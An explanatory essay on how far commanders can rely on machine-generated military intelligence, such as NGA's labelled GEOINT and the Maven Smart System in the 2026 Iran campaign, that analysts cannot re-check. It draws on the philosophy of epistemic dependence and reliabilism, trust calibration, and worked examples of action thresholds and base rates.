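# How Much to Trust Machine-Generated Intelligence When Analysts Cannot Re-Check It

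## What is machine-generated intelligence, and why can analysts not re-check it?

Machine-generated intelligence consists of findings that software produces from sensor or other data, with little or no human analysis before they go out. Examples are "a radar now stands at these coordinates" and "the number of vehicles at this depot has doubled since Monday". Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such software because satellites, drones and listening posts collect far more data than their staffs can look at. The people who receive the findings, from pilots to heads of government, usually cannot redo the analysis, but they must still decide how far to rely on it.

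Most of the public detail about machine-generated intelligence comes from the United States. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) turns satellite imagery, maps and other data with a location attached into geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT. Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, brought machine learning to military intelligence. Its best-known product, the Maven Smart System, is software that US forces use to view intelligence and choose targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users.

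### From sensor to decision

Suppose a satellite photographs a truck-mounted missile launcher beside a road. Before Maven, an analyst had to open the image, search it, recognise the launcher and note its type and position. Now a computer-vision model, a program trained on labelled example images, scans the image first and marks the launcher with a yellow box. According to CSIS, human analysts are still responsible for reviewing and validating these labels, which the platform lets them do quickly. But their job has shifted from searching the image to confirming boxes, and an analyst who does only that will not find a launcher the model missed.

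The next step is fusion, in which the platform combines the detection with other sources on a single map, along with radar returns, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. The version that US Central Command (CENTCOM) ran in 2024 drew on 179 data sources, and the number has grown since. Analysts used to do this by hand, moving between disconnected systems and sometimes collecting printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. This was inefficient, but it meant that a person handled every source and could notice if one was old or odd.

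The next step is the written report. In the *Whitworth transcript* (2024), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, explained that computer vision makes detections and "then sometimes renders automatic findings and text". Large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, have expanded what machines do at this step. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns in them across time. When analysts wrote the text, they had to go back to the evidence to do it.

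Software has also taken over some of the work of delivering intelligence to its readers. Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) covers Senate testimony by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Conley described software "bots" that take Top Secret intelligence about threats, convert the relevant part to the lower Secret level and deliver it to aircrews, which human operators used to do by hand. He said the change "put humans on the loop, instead of in the process", meaning that people supervise the flow and can step in but do not handle each item.

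The last step is the decision to strike, which a person still makes. A Maven user can select the detected launcher, look at a ranked list of aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and order the strike from the same screen. There is dispute over how much of a check this human approval provides. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported a congressional hearing at which Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Mysyshyn argued that the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

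### The label "machine-generated GEOINT"

In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA had begun to mark products that no analyst had worked on. Each one has a standard frame with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* gives the fullest account of the marking. The frame includes a matrix that distinguishes the exploitation (analysis) of the image from the dissemination of the result, either of which a machine may have done. An analyst has looked at the image if only the dissemination was automatic, but if the exploitation was automatic as well, the reader may be the first person to consider the result.

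Whitworth said he wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at, so that they could "assess and possibly ask additional questions". The label helps by showing who or what did the work, but nothing in Whitworth's description suggests that it gives an error rate. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software also fills in the matrix, so readers depend on automation even for the record of what was automated.

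Whitworth said that for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a model might need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". Within nine months, a war had put targeting and warning under more time pressure than any other work the agency supports. The agency has meanwhile moved further towards automation. Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) reports that Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, described a forthcoming framework as NGA's "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization".

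### The pace of the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026 the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran called Operation Epic Fury. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Lopez, 2026). That same day, a strike destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. By 6 April the number of targets struck had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons. CSIS called the first day's figure a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven existed.

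Warnings sped up even more. Conley told the senators that human operators would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to get threat intelligence to a crew, and that the bots did it in two or three seconds, which is roughly 400 to 900 times faster. Conley also said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft". The known losses, which reportedly include some 24 Reaper drones, neither support nor undermine that claim, because nobody can observe how many aircraft would have gone down without the warnings. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, treats the speed as a real operational gain and argues that analysts must still know when to question the machine.

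What would it have taken to check all this? A day has 86,400 seconds, so a thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Assume that an independent re-check takes one analyst four hours: finding the original images, studying them without the software's boxes, reading the other sources and writing down a verdict. The four hours are an illustration and not a measured figure. On that assumption,

1,000 targets × 4 hours = 4,000 analyst-hours a day

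4,000 hours ÷ 8 hours a shift = 500 analysts

and these 500 people would do nothing else and take no days off. For comparison, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting cell with roughly 20 people in the exercises of 2023 and 2024 in which it tried out Maven. Twenty people on eight-hour shifts have 160 working hours a day between them. Spread over a thousand targets, that leaves less than ten minutes each.

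The number of targets on the first day was unusually high. The campaign averaged 342 targets a day, or 13,000 in 38 days, and Al-Monitor's *AI war five things know about Project Maven* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that it settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. At those rates, the number of staff needed to check the targets falls to between 150 and 250.

A larger reservation about the 86 seconds is that it describes how fast bombs and missiles arrived, not necessarily how fast anyone analysed the targets. Caine described the operation as the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. Five analysts could work through the same 4,000 hours in a hundred working days. So for targets that planners chose long in advance, the pace of the strikes does not by itself prove that checking was impossible. It does mean that nobody could repeat the checks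 on the day, and a check made months earlier would miss anything that had changed since.

### Volume, deadline, and analysis that no person can repeat

People often run together three different reasons why re-checking fails. They are worth separating, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar reason is volume. Five hundred analysts is a large but feasible number. The targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than two thousand staff, and the 18th Airborne Corps matched its performance with 20. Reviewing all the raw data, however, would take an impossible number of people. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's satellite imagery. Keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year (85 × 365), and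 the Pentagon's own satellites and drones collect far more.

The number of pictures that go into a model matters for checking because the model can both raise false alarms and miss real targets. An analyst can find the false alarms by reviewing the boxes that the model drew. To find the launchers it missed, somebody has to look at the pictures with no boxes, which are nearly all of the pictures.

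The gap between what machines produce and what analysts can check will probably widen. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says geospatial data could triple over five to ten years, and describes ASPEN, a modernisation programme meant to automate much of the analysis behind warnings. Output is growing too. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military said that one of its systems could generate around 100 targets a day, where people had previously produced about 50 a year. If both figures are right, that is a 730-fold increase, far more than any army has increased its number of analysts.

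A deadline can rule out checking even when there are few items to check. In *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (2026), Lopez reported Caine's statement that about 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they appeared when aircraft were already in the air. By the same arithmetic as before, 53 analysts could check all of these targets, at about 105 a day, and the US military could easily supply that many. But each check would still take four hours, and by then the launcher would have driven off and the aircraft would be short of fuel. Hiring more analysts would shorten the queue but would not make each check much faster. Cockpit warnings are the extreme case, because they are useful only if they arrive within seconds. A crew that waited 20 minutes for an analyst to confirm one would be no better off than before the software existed.

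The remaining reason would hold even for an analyst with unlimited time. In the case of the launcher by the road, a person can look at the photograph and form an opinion without retracing what the model computed. Other findings have no photograph behind them. Suppose the software reports that a brigade's movements over six weeks resemble preparation for an attack, based on thousands of detections and dozens of other feeds. An analyst could spend a year reading those sources, but that would be a different analysis by a different method. If it contradicted the software's, the contradiction alone would not show which was wrong.

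NGA planners anticipated something like this about a decade ago. *GEOINT CONOPS 2022*, an NGA planning document, states that the discipline "has grown beyond the limits of human interpretation and explanation". The document argues for automation, so the phrase may be partly advocacy, and boxes around vehicles probably still far outnumber findings that are harder to check. But language models now read those boxes by the thousand, which increases the share of findings that are hard to check. Hiring more analysts helps with volume, but it does little about deadlines and nothing about an analysis that no person can repeat.

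### The vocabulary of reliance

People who cannot check a finding have to judge the system that produced it. Researchers who study how people use automation have terms for this, some of which are easy to confuse.

Trustworthiness is how likely a system is to be right on a given kind of task under given conditions. In US military tests reported as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Tech Brew. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that the training data was skewed towards deserts and that the success rate dropped in other terrain, so the same software was more trustworthy over desert than elsewhere. Maven has changed a great deal since then, and NGA now lists among Maven's achievements an improvement in accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification,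 and tracking performance". That general claim doesn't show how well the models do in any particular terrain.

Reliance means acting on a system's output, regardless of how one feels about the system. A pilot who thinks little of the software but still turns away from a missile site it reports is relying on it.

Trust calibration means matching reliance to trustworthiness, case by case. For example, an officer calibrates trust by accepting the software's vehicle counts in open desert but asking for an analyst's count in woodland. The idea goes back to Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987 that the human supervisor of a machine must "set his trust to a level corresponding to" its trustworthiness and then use it accordingly. John Lee and Katrina See developed it in a 2004 review of trust in automation that later researchers have relied on heavily. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro,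 Pan and Foulds, 2022), a survey of the field, quotes Muir and explains why trust must be calibrated case by case. A system that scored 99 per cent in testing is wrong once in a hundred times, and an officer cannot tell from the score whether the report on the desk is wrong, or whether it concerns the kind of case on which anyone tested the system.

Confidence calibration is the match between the probabilities a system states and how often it is right. If a model assigns a probability of 90 per cent to each of a thousand detections and about 900 of them are real, its confidence calibration is good at that level. Confidence calibration is a property of the system, whereas trust calibration depends on how the user responds, since a user may ignore good probabilities or act on bad ones.

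People can rely on automated output too much or too little. Automation bias, which experimenters have studied at length, is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Cancro and colleagues give the example of operators who trusted a Patriot missile battery's proposed course of action and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated output that is more reliable than the alternative. As an example, they cite an estimate that pre-trial detention would have fallen by 41.9 per cent, with no increase in crime, if judges had followed software that predicts whether defendants will fail to appear for trial.

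Both terms are defined relative to the system's actual accuracy, so nobody can apply them by watching only the user. An officer who accepts every report without question shows automation bias if the system is often wrong, but may be behaving sensibly if it is almost always right.

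## Can it be reasonable to rely on an analysis that nobody can check?

When philosophers first argued for relying on analyses that one cannot check, they were thinking of human experts. A patient who accepts a cardiologist's diagnosis has usually not seen the evidence and could not judge it, yet few people would call the patient foolish. The reasons this trust is sensible apply only partly to software.

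### Epistemic dependence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it, as most people do when they believe that smoking causes lung cancer. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a claim and a layman, B, has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, for instance because B knows that A has done the necessary research. If B believes the claim on that basis, B is epistemically dependent on A. Hardwig argues that B's belief is rational even if B could never do the research, cannot judge its quality and does not understand A's reasons.

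Hardwig's main argument is that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, because there is too much evidence for one person to examine in a lifetime. And if depending on experts were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which seems absurd.

Experts depend on others too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured some 300,000 events in photographs to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained, and none could have done the experiment alone.

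On this account, a layman can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Also, B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for the claim itself, which is no better supported after B learns of A's research than before. So a chain of people who rely on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

That requirement is hard to meet when the chain ends with a program. A general relies on a staff officer, who relies on a program that has marked a launcher in an image no person has examined. The program probably does not have reasons in Hardwig's sense. The people who tested it have evidence of how often it was right in the past, but not of whether a launcher stands beside this particular road. The main question for anyone who relies on the report is whether such evidence is enough.

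### Epistemic opacity

Human experts can usually go back over at least some of their reasoning, but nobody can do this for a large computation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its elements that matter for justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know them all. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line, but "no human can examine and justify every element" of a large simulation.

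Humphreys attributed the difficulty of checking a computation to its speed. If it ran slowly enough, a person could in principle follow each step. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two obstacles: the computer may discard the steps before anyone can see them, and even a complete record might take too long to check.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that all the numbers inside a neural network are open to inspection. But people generally don't know what each part contributes to the answer, so slowing the computation down would not be enough to let them check it.

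Opacity need not matter when someone can verify the output by other means, as Duede also notes. It matters most for findings such as the brigade's apparent preparations for an attack, and for photographs that nobody has time to open.

### The reliabilist argument

Durán and Formanek accept that people cannot survey these computations, but argue that it can still be reasonable to believe the results. They build on process reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine gives no reason to expect another.

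Process reliabilism has an awkward consequence for a headquarters. An officer who followed an untested system would be justified if the system happened to be good, although nobody had any reason to think so. Durán and Formanek therefore add a requirement in their own version, computational reliabilism: anyone who says that a method of checking the system is reliable must give reasons for saying so. They name four sources of reliability:

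- tests that the program correctly implements its underlying model and that its results match measurements;
- agreement between models built in different ways;
- the past successes and failures of the techniques;
- the judgement of experts, which they consider weak on its own.

They admit they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. In the case of a launcher, the chain could sensibly end with ground truth, such as a patrol going to the road to look.

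Applied to a single intelligence report, the argument runs as follows:

1. The process is usually right in conditions of this kind.
2. This case is of that kind.
3. Nothing signals an exception.
4. So a person may believe the output, to the degree that the process is usually right.

If the process is right nine times in ten, the argument supports at most 90 per cent confidence. The launcher may not be there even if all three premises are true.

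### What a track record has to show

The first premise needs support from a track record, and developers' test scores provide weaker support than they appear to. Developers normally test a network on examples held back from the same collection used for training. Duede argues that success on such a test cannot by itself justify reliance. Training often produces several models that score equally well but behave differently in use. In many fields, unusual events are also so varied that a test set will miss most kinds, even though some unusual event comes up quite often in use. The premise therefore needs results from realistic conditions, and how many checked cases are needed is a statistical question.

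The record must also measure the right thing. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored about 95 per cent. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, the score dropped to 48 per cent, which suggests that the network had originally found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that the 95 per cent score still does not justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, not on faces.

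A reliabilist can accept this verdict and still rely on track records. The score measured how well the network reproduced the labels in one collection of photographs, not how often it would pick out criminals elsewhere. Military systems can have the same defect. If analysts' opinions supplied the labels for "command post", a high score shows that the software reproduces their judgments, including the mistaken ones.

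Humphreys has raised a different objection, that whether a system is "usually right" depends on how many errors it makes, not how serious they are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a face-recognition system with an excellent record that identifies the wrong person as a criminal suspect. Humphreys holds that one sufficiently serious error can be grounds for no longer calling the system reliable, even though it barely changes the error rate. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection.

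Humphreys' objection seems to get much of its force from how harmful the error is. That harm affects how sure someone should be before acting, but not how likely the next report is to be true. A strange error can, however, reveal that a system's earlier successes are a poor guide to new cases. One well-known classifier called a husky a wolf because there was snow in the picture. This showed that its earlier successes had depended on the background, so they didn't indicate how well it would classify dogs in snow.

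### The reference class problem

The second premise is that the present case is of the kind the system has done well on. This premise faces the reference class problem, because every case belongs to many kinds and the system may have a different success rate for each.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that testers have checked 10,000 of a system's detections, and that a new report concerns a launcher in woodland.

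| Kind of case | Checked | Right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All detections | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Detections in woodland | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Launchers in woodland | 12 | 6 | 50% |

All three rates are correct, and the new report falls under all of them. The last row describes it best, but twelve cases are too few to give a reliable rate. If the officer also considers that the image was taken on a winter evening, there may be no earlier cases left to compare. The usual advice is to choose the narrowest category with enough checked cases. That is sensible, but somebody still has to judge which features matter and how many cases are enough.

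The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that any statement of reliability requires a way to determine the range of cases over which to measure it. Courts face a similar difficulty. Biedermann's *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy* separates the reliability of a forensic method from the accuracy of the report before the court.

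The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows how an excellent record can mislead. Engineers had reused guidance software that had worked properly on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal velocity, which produced a number too large for the space the program allowed. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The engineers had in effect treated the software's record as evidence about all Ariane flights, when it was evidence only about flights below a certain horizontal velocity.

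A medical example is less clear. Durán calls some systems only locally reliable and cites Watson for Oncology, IBM's software for recommending cancer treatments. It reportedly did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. That disagreement does not prove that the software was wrong, however, and reporters found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims about the system.

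In war the problem is worse, because an opponent can deliberately change the kind of case the software faces. An army that learns the software does badly in woodland has a reason to put its launchers there.

### Exceptions that nobody would notice

The third premise, that nothing signals an exception, provides little support unless an exception would have produced a signal. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a driver resting with closed eyes in a parked car who hears someone describe the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The driver had noticed no sign of a problem earlier only because their eyes were closed.

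A signal is also no use if the operator cannot interpret it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of software faults. It displayed error messages, but Durán notes that they were often cryptic and that the operators lacked the training to understand them. A system can satisfy the third premise only if it can detect failures and its users can interpret the signal.

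### Instrument, witness or expert

People already rely on three kinds of sources that they cannot fully check, so we can ask which of them intelligence software resembles.

Physics justifies relying on a mercury thermometer. Mercury expands as it warms and freezes at about minus 39 degrees Celsius, so the maker knows where the thermometer will fail without testing it on every cold day. Duede distinguishes instruments like this from simulations, which follow a procedure derived from theory. In both cases somebody can explain why the output should match the facts. Deep learning offers no comparable explanation, according to Duede, and scientists can rarely say under what conditions a given model will fail.

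A witness is a better model in one respect, because others can check the conditions under which the observation was made. Goldman observes that jurors who did not see a crime can still find out whether the witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is. Likewise, an officer can find out whether a satellite passed overhead, whether cloud covered the road and how small an object the camera can resolve. These checks take minutes and can be enough to reject a report, but they cannot show that the software interpreted the image correctly.

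Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. This may not apply to reports written by a language model, because trust in human speakers may rest on experience. Goldman suggests that children may learn to believe speakers by seeing them look at the things they talk about. Readers of machine-written reports have no similar experience to draw on unless somebody has compared earlier reports with the facts.

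Software that draws conclusions from many sources looks most like an expert, but an expert has usually trained in a recognised discipline, can answer questions and has colleagues who can spot a bad argument. Duede concludes that reliance on deep learning needs its own justification, because neither the instrument model nor the expert model fits. Duede seems right that neither model can supply the whole justification, but some of the tests that people apply to experts remain useful.

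### Which marks of expertise carry over

Goldman's paper lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree. Some of these are more useful than others when the expert is a machine.

The experts' arguments are the evidence that carries over worst to language models. A novice who cannot assess an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman warns that quick and smooth answers are a poor guide, since skilled debaters can produce them without knowing more. They are an even poorer guide with language models, which can write fluently whether or not they are right.

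Agreement among other experts supports relying on an analysis only if those experts are at least partly independent. When a guru's followers repeat the guru's opinion, their agreement adds no evidence, and neither does agreement among ten copies of one model.

Certification by an outside tester is the software counterpart of a human expert's credentials. But a certificate covers only one version of the software under the conditions of the test, and an update may make it obsolete, whereas a medical degree is evidence of a general competence that changes slowly. Human credentials should not be overrated either. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, points to evidence that experts judging under uncertainty may do no better than novices, or even than chance.

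Evidence of bias still matters, but the bias to look for is that of the software's developers and buyers, who have careers to protect as the software does not. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. NGA, the agency responsible for Maven, says that the programme meets or exceeds human performance. That may be true, but NGA's role is a reason to want figures from somebody else.

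Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, and it is also the kind of evidence that applies best to software. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. A report of a launcher can be checked in the same way if a drone later flies over the spot. The finding about the brigade is harder to judge, because if no attack comes, the software may have been wrong or the enemy commander may have called the attack off.

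### Reasons that a decision maker can state

People who order a strike or an evacuation may have to justify it afterwards, and "the system said so" does not seem like an adequate answer. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that responsible users must be able to justify believing a system's results, rather than simply assume they are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

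Reasons for relying on a source also count as reasons for accepting its conclusions. Goldman points out that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may have other reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. An officer could say that the system had been right in 93 of 100 checked cases in similar terrain, that the image was 40 minutes old, and that the fault checks were working and found nothing. Anyone can examine and dispute those statements. American courts already accept something similar. According to Durán, under the federal rule on expert evidence they consider, among other things, whether the error rates of the expert's method are known.

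This only partly answers the objection, because the officer would have the same reasons for relying on any report of that kind, true or false. Those reasons explain why it was sensible to rely on the system, but not what went wrong in the case of a person harmed by an error.

The reasons for relying on an analysis that nobody can check can also be bad reasons that nobody can challenge. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of the British Post Office, whose accounting software wrongly showed money missing from branches. The authorities prosecuted more than 700 people who ran branches. Many others paid the supposed shortfall, knowing that nobody would take their word against the computer's. Accountability therefore requires that outsiders, including the people a system accuses, can see and contest the evidence for its reliability.

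### Trust or mere reliance?

Engineers and psychologists speak freely of trusting machines, but many philosophers object that trust is more than reliance. A person feels betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, rather than just disappointed as they would be with a faulty thermometer, because the friend knew that somebody was depending on them. On this view, people can rely on software but not trust it, since it has no concern for those who depend on it. Knowles and colleagues make the related point that systems that seem to distrust people have no beliefs or fears, but one can reasonably ascribe those attitudes to their human owners.

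The dispute is partly about words. Durán and Formanek use "trusting" a simulation's results to mean little more than being justified in believing them, and nobody denies that this is possible. But the dispute also affects who must answer for a failure. If only people can be trusted, an officer relies on the software and trusts the people who built it, tested it and promised to report its faults. They can break a promise and be blamed for it. This also partly repairs Hardwig's chain, because it now ends with people who have evidence, though only about the system.

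*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes relying on AI as a form of delegation, which is a decision about how to decide. In its example, a hiker in fog reaches a fork in the trail and asks an AI tool which way to go. The tool recommends the shorter path, which has no trees for shelter. A storm breaks, and the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about which path was shorter, but the hiker also needed to know whether to go on at all. Similarly, a report can be right that a launcher is beside the road without settling whether anyone should strike it.

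## How sure must a decision maker be before acting?

How sure someone must be before acting on a report depends on how serious the consequences of being wrong would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The claim about the drug needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake could kill someone. Doctors also adjust how sure they need to be. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because malaria can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

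### The action threshold

A simple formula turns this idea into a number. Let p be the probability that a report is true, C_wrong the cost of acting on a false report, and C_missed the cost of ignoring a true one. The expected cost of an action is its average cost over many such cases. Acting on the report has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × C_missed. So acting is cheaper when

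(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_missed

and solving for p gives

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90 per cent if acting wrongly is nine times as bad as failing to act when action was needed. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the harm from both mistakes can be measured in any common unit.

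The threshold for acting can be far below 50 per cent. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. A lecture called *Treatment Thresholds & Value of Information* calculates the threshold for treating a suspected blood clot in the lung. It puts the benefit of treating a patient who has a clot at 0.240 and the harm of treating one who doesn't at 0.008, which gives a threshold of 3.2 per cent. At that threshold, a doctor would be right to treat about 30 patients without a clot for each one who had it.

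Detection software applies a threshold before anyone sees its output. The model gives each object a score, and the software draws a box only if the score is above a cut-off that somebody chose. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on computer intrusion alerts, proposes replacing the usual cut-off of 50 per cent with the formula above. Alternatively, the software could provide only a probability and leave the decision to the commander. Rudner considers a similar proposal for scientists and replies that settling on a probability already involves judging how much evidence is enough. That seems right, but a commander who has the probability can at least apply different thresholds to different actions, which isn't possible with only a box.

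### The launcher example

In an invented example, a system scans 100,000 objects a day, 100 of which are missile launchers. It detects 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other objects.

True alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alerts: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

Probability that an alert is right: 95 ÷ (95 + 999) = 8.7 per cent

An officer who receives one of these alerts could order a strike or send a drone to take a closer look. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as missing a launcher, the officer should strike only when the probability that a launcher is there exceeds 20/21, or 95.2 per cent. If missing a launcher is 20 times as bad as wasting a drone flight, the threshold for sending the drone is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. At a probability of 8.7 per cent, the officer should send the drone but not strike.

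In the daily totals, a wasted flight counts as 1, a missed launcher as 20 and a wrong strike as 400. The totals are calculated as if a drone always recognises a launcher and the army can then destroy it.

| Response to all 1,094 alerts | Mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 95 missed launchers | 1,900 |
| Send drones | 999 wasted flights | 999 |
| Strike | 999 wrong strikes | 399,600 |

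The five launchers that the system failed to detect add another 100 to each row.

Nobody knows exactly how bad each mistake would be. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) observes that people often treat the threshold as fixed and known when it is uncertain. But the officer can often decide without an exact figure. Striking on an 8.7 per cent alert makes sense only if missing a launcher is at least 10.5 times as bad as a wrong strike (999 ÷ 95). Someone might believe that about a launcher carrying a nuclear missile, but probably not about an ordinary one.

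### Why "99 per cent accurate" says little

The system in the example classifies 98,996 of the 100,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate. Yet more than nine in ten of its alerts are wrong. The accuracy figure is high because nearly all the objects scanned are trucks, sheds and other things that the system correctly ignored. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate but find no launchers. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general.

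The accuracy figure leaves out the base rate, which here is one launcher per thousand objects. Suppose the same system scanned only a suspected launch area, with 100 launchers among 1,000 objects. It would still give 95 true alerts but only 9 false ones, so an alert would be right 91.3 per cent of the time. That is ten times better with no change to the software, but still not enough for a strike.

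Developers' tests can therefore mislead, because launchers often make up a far larger share of the objects in a test than in the field. In a test where half the objects were launchers, 99 per cent of this system's alerts would be right. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, which is easiest to follow in odds. In the test, the odds that an alert is right are 95 to 1. In the field, there are 999 other objects for each launcher, so the odds fall to 95 to 999, which is again a probability of 8.7 per cent. The conversion works only if launchers and other objects look the same in the field as they did in the test.

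*HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on finding bad citations in research papers. If 2 per cent of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. That model is no longer current, but even the best tool in the test would have raised four or five false alarms for each bad citation it caught.

The US military had a base-rate problem with its Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reported that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But they also fired at coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries wrongly engaged about one flight in 20,000, a far lower error rate than the 1 per cent in the launcher example. Even so, two of the eleven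 engagements were against friendly aircraft, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

The board wrote that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software, a design meant for heavy missile attacks. Missiles would make up a much larger share of the objects on the radar in such an attack. Besides the base rate, the causes included the very poor performance of the system for identifying friendly aircraft and the batteries' weak links to other units. The board recommended giving operators more control.

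### What the formula takes for granted

The simple formula assumes that correct decisions have no cost. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) gives a general version that defines C_wrong as the extra cost of acting on a false report compared with correctly ignoring it, and C_missed as the extra cost of ignoring a true report compared with correctly acting on it. A drone burns fuel even when it finds a launcher, so C_missed falls to 19 and the threshold for sending the drone rises from 4.8 to 5 per cent.

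The same paper shows how much the threshold can vary. The paper is about software that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. When the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5 to 5.5 per cent, the threshold for acting on a detection falls from 38.1 to 21.8 per cent. Similarly, a launcher about to fire at a city justifies a lower threshold than one under repair.

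All the costs must also be measured from the same starting point. Elkan found this mistake in a well-known data set on German bank loans. Its cost table listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. An army would make a similar mistake if it counted destroying a launcher as a gain of 20 and missing it as a loss of 20, because that counts the same launcher twice.

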